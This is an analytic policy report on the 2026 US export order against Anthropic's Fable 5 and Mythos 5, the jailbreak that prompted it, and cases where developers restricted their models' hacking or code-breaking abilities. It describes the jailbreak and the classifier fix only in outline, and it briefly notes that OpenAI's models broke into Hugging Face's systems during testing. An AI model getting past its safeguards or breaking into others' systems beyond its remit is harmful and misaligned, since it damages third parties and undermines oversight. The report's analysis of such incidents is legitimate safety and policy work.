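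Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit code, even the much weaker Haiku 4.5. If the baseline includes those models, the jailbreak added almost nothing on these tasks. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but there was some outside support for it. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, told Axios that the researchers had asked what any defender would ask.

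The comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers had unlocked, and a skilled attacker might have taken the technique further. Fable runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic says is better than any other model, and all but the best human experts, at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. An official worried about those abilities would not be very reassured that Haiku could do the first few tasks. In Fable's favour, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards before its release, and none had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

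None of these tests compared Fable with the tools that foreign intelligence services already have, although those services were the users Lutnick named in his letter.

### How the government lifted the order

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by 14 June and met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", more than 100 American companies and agencies he listed in an annex. The permission covered foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He did not mention Fable. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that he kept the right to adjust the requirements if circumstances changed.

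On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable came back the next day. According to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in the Express Tribune, Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

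Anthropic published its own, more detailed list of commitments. It promised to give designated officials expanded early access to models that advance national security capabilities, and to those models' safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them test. It also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, set aside computing power for official tests and research, and work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard.

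The technical fix was a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. If 1% of attempts still got through and each attempt were independent, a user who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. Someone who tries 100 times is also easier to notice. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests from ordinary programmers. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. That makes it harder to explain why the old safeguards justified a worldwide suspension.

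### The powers that Lutnick cited

The letter of 12 June was an is-informed letter, which lets BIS impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without publishing a rule or asking for comments. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that officials had used such letters fairly often to restrict chip exports to China, usually to particular customers. The letters are private and often precede a public rule. The breadth of this letter was unprecedented, as it covered every foreign national anywhere. Lutnick threatened Anthropic with criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply.

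He cited two powers. The first, section 744.22 of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users, or serving military-intelligence purposes, in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the second power, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

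Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick named the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence but did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, likewise found no basis in the letter for why the restrictions were necessary. The fear was reasonable. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), thinks the models' reported offensive abilities gave officials a factual basis on the public record. But it finds no precedent for using a rule about a few countries to require a licence for the whole world.

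The order left Americans free to use both models, and Anthropic had just admitted that it could not verify nationality, so a Russian officer could evade the order by posing as an American. Officials could argue that a narrower order would have been easy to evade, since the same officer could open an account from Cyprus, but the broader order had the same weakness. Export law also gave Lutnick no obvious way to ban domestic use, even though a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal.

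### Whether using a model is an export

Under the EAR, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. If an American chip company shows controlled designs to an Indian engineer in its Texas office, that counts as an export to India. The order covers a foreign student in Boston who types a question into Fable only if the model is controlled technology and answering the question releases it.

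*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that the weights fit export law better than any other part of a model, because anyone who has them can run a copy. But a control on weights alone would hardly affect customers and would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers who might have to fix the flaw.

Lutnick imposed export controls on the models themselves. The Export Administration Regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown notes that he did not identify one.

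The case against treating access as a release is strong. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, BIS took the view that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Fable users see the model's answers but not its weights or code. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though people can sometimes, with difficulty, work out source code from it. Doing the same from a chatbot's answers is more laborious, so it is hard to see why those answers should count as a release.

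The government's best reply is that foreigners could use distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models this way, so it can't easily claim that answers reveal nothing. But distillation takes far more questions than an ordinary user asks, and a limit on bulk use would address it better than a ban on every foreigner.

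Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that individual answers could be controlled technology. If Fable explained how to build a restricted hacking tool, that explanation would clearly have been released to the user. This theory also comes closest to addressing the actual danger, but it fits Lutnick's letter poorly because he restricted all use of the models, including requests to correct spelling.

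Legal opinion was divided. Rozenshtein thought the legal authority for the order was at least plausible on its face, unlike the authority for the Pentagon's designation. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Treasury's sanctions powers would not have been an obvious substitute. Treasury has applied them to cloud services for Russia, but Congress has exempted "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

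Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised Anthropic's customers to check whether their own software automatically passed foreign employees' requests to a restricted model, because that could count as a deemed export by the customer.

### A lawsuit without a ruling

One of those customers, the American company Legion LegalTech, had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, and it signalled that it would also seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). The company argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

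Legion dropped the case after the government lifted the order, so the court never decided whether access is an export. One of Legion's lawyers says in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that every company building on American AI still faces the same risk of sudden disruption. Anthropic complied and negotiated. It had a stock market flotation ahead and daily talks under way, so it had good reason to prefer a quick settlement to a test case.

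### How well the state judged

The government restricted the models about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent. Officials who take months over an ordinary classification can move fast when they think they must. Supporters of state judgment rightly claim this speed as an advantage, because it is valuable when a capability might spread. But officials had known about Fable before its release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test the model and approved its deployment. If so, the state reversed its own judgment within three days on the basis of one company's report, and gave Anthropic an hour and a half to respond.

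The reasons given for the order also varied. Lutnick wrote about foreign military intelligence, while Sacks wrote about the jailbreak. According to Tom's Hardware, Semafor's source said officials also suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that nobody had raised this suspicion in the talks about the jailbreak. The jailbreak cannot explain the whole order, because bypassing Fable's safeguards does not make Mythos 5 more dangerous in the hands of partners who already have it with fewer safeguards. Officials probably also had the Glasswing list in mind, and the 26 June annex of approved partners fits this.

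Officials published no test of their own. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two standards they might have applied. An incremental-risk standard would restrict a model only if it gave an adversary something unavailable elsewhere, while a capability-based standard would restrict any model with a dangerous ability. Anthropic's defence succeeds under the first standard but is irrelevant under the second. Hoefer acknowledges the case for the second, since a capability cannot be recalled once it has spread, and proof that it was new may come too late. The second standard is also easier to administer. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pass the bar that Mythos had set. That sounds more like a comparison between models, but the government did not publish the bar.

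Whether the order was proportionate depends on numbers that nobody has published. Suppose officials thought there was a 5% chance that attackers would extend the jailbreak to the full abilities of Mythos before Anthropic could stop them. A suspension would then be worthwhile if the damage from the attacks exceeded 20 times its cost. Attacks on banks or power grids could easily do that much damage. But officials would also have to count the harm to defenders, who lost the same tool. CEPA considers this harm the main effect of the order.

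Parts of the NSA were among those defenders. Some of its analysts learned they would lose Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, although the agency may have kept earlier versions under other arrangements. A US official told *The Economist*'s defence editor that the agency's red teams, which attack friendly networks to find weaknesses, had lost access because their permission came through Glasswing. The official also said that Senator Warner had misunderstood the NSA's director when he described Mythos breaking into classified systems, and that the work had been a red-team exercise. If the NSA did push for the controls, it helped cause some of its own testers to lose access to the model.

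The administration's defenders have a good case on one point, that a developer with hundreds of millions of users has a strong incentive to call a flaw minor. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had paused access instead of dismissing the report. Sacks thought it inconsistent for a company that had warned the world about Mythos to dismiss a route to it. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* describes the order more sympathetically, as a contested safety measure that officials carried out with the wrong tool, probably because no other was immediately available.

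Others suspected that the order was revenge for the Pentagon dispute. Sacks denied any connection, but Hegseth celebrated the order and wrote that it proved him right to have thrown Anthropic out. The treatment of OpenAI is some evidence against the suspicion, since on 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. However, that request came before the launch, while Anthropic received a binding order after it had launched its models.

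The government quickly corrected itself, and Commerce Department spokesman Benno Kass noted that the matter had taken two weeks to resolve. But Anthropic had to obtain that correction in private talks, without published criteria for lifting the order or an independent body to review the evidence. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick who would decide and by what standard. Their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), contains 12 questions, including whether other public models had the same capability and whether the department had evaluated them all alike. They also asked whether it had followed the interagency and public notice procedure that the 2018 act sets out for emerging technologies.

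### Allies without access

After weeks of negotiation, Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June. The EU lost that access within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The Next Web (2026) also lists NATO among the bodies cut off without notice. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The European Commission warned that the controls should not be discriminatory, as Bertuzzi's *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) reports.

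In practice Americans also lost access to the models, so everyone was treated alike for the first two weeks. Actual discrimination against foreigners began on 26 June, when Lutnick's list of partners included only American institutions.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, conclude that access to advanced models is becoming part of national cyber defence and that the producing state can withdraw it within days, even from allies. They think few countries could afford to train such models themselves. They recommend that the others negotiate guarantees of access, run what they can on their own computers and keep open-weight models in reserve. Those open-weight models would often be Chinese. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* notes reports that the best Chinese ones do most of what Fable 5 does, and American export controls cannot restrict them.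 A restriction meant to keep a capability from Chinese intelligence could therefore push allied governments towards Chinese suppliers.

The effects may have outlasted the order. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute, though comparable American bodies had access, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. British officials feared a wider turn towards protectionism. Anthropic has not explained the decision, so linking it to the June order is a guess. If the practice spread, allies would lose the chance to check an American assessment against their own.

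### The call for a statutory process

Anthropic accepted state power over releases in principle. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) recounts that two days before the order, Amodei had called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties. He wanted the government to be able to block models that the tests found unacceptably risky. On 12 June the company repeated that the government should have this power, through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei's proposed tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. A law limited to those areas would have covered the dispute over Fable but not a model that plans battles.

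Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a way to score jailbreaks. One of the four criteria, "capability gain", measures uplift as how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond whatever tools already exist, including weaker models. The others are how many kinds of attack the jailbreak helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could find the technique. Amazon's discovery would score low on capability gain, so officials who prefer the capability-based view have reason to want a say in the scoring.

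Rozenshtein thinks Congress must set standards and a procedure if Washington is going to switch models on and off. The most relevant bill, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House in January, before the order. It would let BIS control foreigners' remote use of items that the EAR cover. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power in June, when the bill was still pending. The bill would settle much of the argument about exports, but it wouldn't help decide which models are dangerous enough to need access controls.

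BIS could act sooner by issuing a rule. Mayer Brown suggests that it put models above a stated technical level into a temporary category of the control list, so that every developer would know which models were covered. The administration relied instead on the voluntary framework under its executive order of 2 June. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes that order and the export letter as parts of one shift, in which decisions about who may use the best models move from open politics to national security.

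## Cases where developers restricted a capability first

The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only after Anthropic had released them. In at least four other cases in 2026, a developer found a capability useful to armed forces or spies and limited it before any government publicly required it to do so. All four concerned hacking or code-breaking.

### Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer the model to the public. In the system card, Anthropic attributes the decision to the model's "large increase in capabilities". According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the company had reported that the model found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser on its own.

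Anthropic instead gave early access to defenders, through Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026) names Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the first partners, and reports roughly 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. MeriTalk reports that Anthropic also discussed the model's cyber capabilities with US officials, although it was in two legal disputes with the government at the time.

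Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. This figure does not show how many of the flaws were fixed, or how many the partners would have found with other tools. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that AI may now be finding flaws faster than organisations can repair them. Still, the figure suggests that the delay gave defenders something useful to do.

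The public had no access to a model of this class for nine weeks, until Anthropic released Fable 5 with strong safeguards on 9 June. The state issued its export order three days later.

Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview even though its Responsible Scaling Policy, at least in its July version, has no threshold for cyberattacks. So a developer can hold a model back without a written rule requiring it, and can profit from doing so. Woodward and Rogoyski note that developers under financial pressure mix their marketing with announcements about how dangerous their models are. Limiting access cost Anthropic sales, but it also advertised the model to large companies around the world as something special.

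### OpenAI slows down Astra

On 6 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capability in Astra, which it had not yet released. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

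The next day, OpenAI announced its conclusion and put some Astra work on hold. A White House official says in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the company had volunteered its plan to delay the release.

Some of the delay came from an accident in July, when models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. OpenAI was therefore acting only partly on foresight about Astra.

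OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, less than four weeks after the first warning, confirmed that the model met the critical threshold. In expert-led tests, Astra had taken control of a computer through a hardened browser by combining previously unknown flaws. OpenAI nevertheless judged its new safeguards sufficient for release, but at first opened the most advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, against 59% for the previous model, and further filters backed up these refusals.

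OpenAI's restriction was only partly voluntary. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards during development once a model reaches the critical level, even if it never plans to release the model. OpenAI wrote that rule, but the state could have punished the company under California's law for ignoring it. In early August, OpenAI only suspected that the model had reached that level, so it acted sooner than the rule's wording requires.

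### Moonshot removes training data

According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October. The removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%.

The new model gained 48 percentage points on its predecessor, compared with the 57.5 it would have gained without the removal, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. Much of the remaining gain probably came from better general programming and reasoning, which a company can hardly remove from a model it wants to sell to programmers.

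Even Kimi K3 had some ability to attack real networks. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American test in which it attacked a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models, tested with their safeguards switched off, completed it six or seven times.

Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so changing the training was one of the few precautions open to it. The restriction has no end date, but anyone with the skill and the computing power can train a downloaded copy on the missing material. Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, Moonshot gave up the ability to tighten its limits later.

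### Weaknesses in cryptography

Codes had military value long before computers existed. Modern cryptography relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. An intelligence service that finds a shortcut can read messages their senders think are safe, but it then has to consider whether its rivals know the shortcut too.

Developers have published some of their findings about cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two improved attacks that researchers found with Mythos Preview, neither of which affected any system in use. Later findings did affect systems in use, and the companies withheld them.

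In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the official standards for post-quantum cryptography, which use different mathematics to withstand quantum computers. The companies see no immediate threat to the public.

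The companies say they reported the weaknesses promptly to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods, and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, adds that private talks had been under way since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

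The NSA then asked for a pause. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story in Geo News, cites sources who say that all three companies stopped AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request. Anthropic's work has been on hold since October, and Google's nearly stopped in November. VandeHei is less sure that everyone complied, and the joint statement does not mention a pause.

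The public heard about the weaknesses on 2 December. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office announced "recent discoveries" by AI companies but saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move to quantum-resistant encryption faster. Most people were unsure what this meant. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published an unrelated, theoretical attack on some of the newer cryptography, and there were rumours of a larger breakthrough. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), a US official was assuring reporters by Saturday that people did not need to hoard food.

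The developers found and reported the weaknesses, and by their own account limited who could see them. The pause in research was the state's idea. The companies are also withholding their discovery timelines, so an outsider cannot tell whether "promptly" means two days or two months, or whether the companies restricted access before officials asked them to.

### Goldwasser's objection

In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) supports careful disclosure but objects to slowing research. She won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She argues that people trust a cipher because many experts have tried and failed to break it, so fewer attempts mean less reason for trust. She also thinks nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country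 or a few laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic cite this argument with approval in their statement. That would be odd if both had stopped the research, unless they had done so reluctantly.

The timing supports her. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If that gap also holds for cryptography, and Chinese researchers kept working at the same pace, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the lead. OpenAI and Anthropic expect to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, and many organisations will take longer. A rival might find the weaknesses before then, whatever American companies do.

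The NSA's case for a pause is stronger than this arithmetic suggests. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work, and a pause would leave less to steal. Defenders also already know they should replace the old systems, and don't need to see more attacks to decide that. But a pause could stop researchers from finding a flaw in the replacements, which would be the most serious kind to miss. Withholding the details of known weaknesses while testing the new standards as hard as possible would address most of both concerns, provided the companies can protect the results.

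Reuters' sources say the NSA is considering going further, with security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work and a right to see significant code-breaking results first. Sam Altman thinks the government is right to make such decisions. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, says there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One source said foreign cryptographers might have their own discoveries classified and lose the right to read them.

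A first look would also give the NSA, the country's main code-breaking agency, a chance to exploit a weakness before anyone repairs it. In this case the NSA has prioritised defence, at least in public, by telling operators to abandon vulnerable systems. It might choose differently when a weakness affects mostly foreign systems.

### The voluntary review of the 1980s

The NSA has previously asked to review research before publication. In the late 1970s, university researchers began to publish strong ciphers, and the agency's director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, worried that open research would help foreign governments protect their messages. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened a study group of academics and the NSA's general counsel. In February 1981, the group recommended that authors send cryptography papers to the agency before publication. Under this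 proposal, the NSA could ask authors to change or withhold a paper, and an advisory committee would hear disputes, but authors would remain free to refuse.

George Davida, a computer scientist in the group, dissented because he thought restraints on research would do more harm than good. In 1978 the government had put a secrecy order on one of his own inventions, which it lifted after protests.

The weakness of voluntary review showed in 1989, when Xerox submitted a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle that described new ciphers, and the NSA asked the company not to publish it. Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. But a reviewer had passed a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and civil liberties campaigner, who posted it on an internet newsgroup. Merkle presented the work at a conference the following year. The review gradually ended without ever becoming compulsory. In the 1990s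 the government relied on export controls, which Reuters reports also eventually failed.

The comparison with 2026 is imperfect. Many of the 1980s papers proposed new ways to protect messages, whereas the recent findings are weaknesses in existing methods, and it is easier to justify keeping weaknesses secret. Advanced models also need computing power that only a few companies have, while a professor in 1981 needed almost no equipment. This makes restrictions easier to enforce now, because a request has to reach three companies rather than every mathematics department. Xerox's response and the leak are the parts most likely to recur. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may find a voluntary request hard to refuse, and one leaked copy was enough to make Xerox's restraint pointless.

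### Nothing comparable for conventional weapons

In each of the four cases, the developer was already testing for the ability it restricted. OpenAI had a written threshold, Moonshot had a test score to lower, and Anthropic's researchers were trying to find flaws in software and ciphers. No developer has publicly delayed, withheld or retrained a model because of what it could do in targeting, battle planning or drone warfare.

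Anthropic has come closest, with its tests on locating people and steering drones. But its published responses to military misuse have been use restrictions and enforcement. It kept Mythos Preview from the public, but it has not announced that any score on these tests would lead it to do the same with another model.

A lack of routine tests partly explains why developers have restricted cyber capability but not conventional military capability. Delay is also more useful in cybersecurity. A software company can repair a flaw in nine weeks and send the repair to every customer, but a country whose neighbour has learned to plan attacks faster cannot improve its air defences that quickly. Developers are also exposed to hacking, and OpenAI and Anthropic are now replacing cryptography in their own systems, whereas a foreign brigade's planning does not threaten them directly. Conventional capability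 may also have seemed less dangerous so far, in which case nobody had a reason to restrict it.

### Failures that nobody announces

These cases are a biased sample, because companies have much more reason to announce that they restricted a capability than to announce that they didn't. Suppose developers found 20 dangerous capabilities in a year, restricted five, and published only those five decisions. Outsiders would see a restriction in every case they knew about and might conclude that developers always act, although the true rate would be 25%.

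Developers can also keep restrictions secret. Four days before the government's announcement, the mathematical consultant John D. Cook (2026) offered a reason in *Cryptography in the Age of AI* to suspect that the laboratories were not withholding encryption breakthroughs. An outsider could reasonably ask whether they were, but the companies had already been talking to the NSA for months.

VandeHei reports that the administration has quietly rejected or pulled back several models. Some delays that looked voluntary may therefore have been the government's decision. It is equally possible that a developer has held back a model's ability to plan battles and told only a defence ministry.

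Failures that become public usually have a victim. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, so Hugging Face had its own reason to investigate. If a developer notices that a model is unusually good at planning attacks and sells it anyway, the people harmed may never learn that a model was involved.
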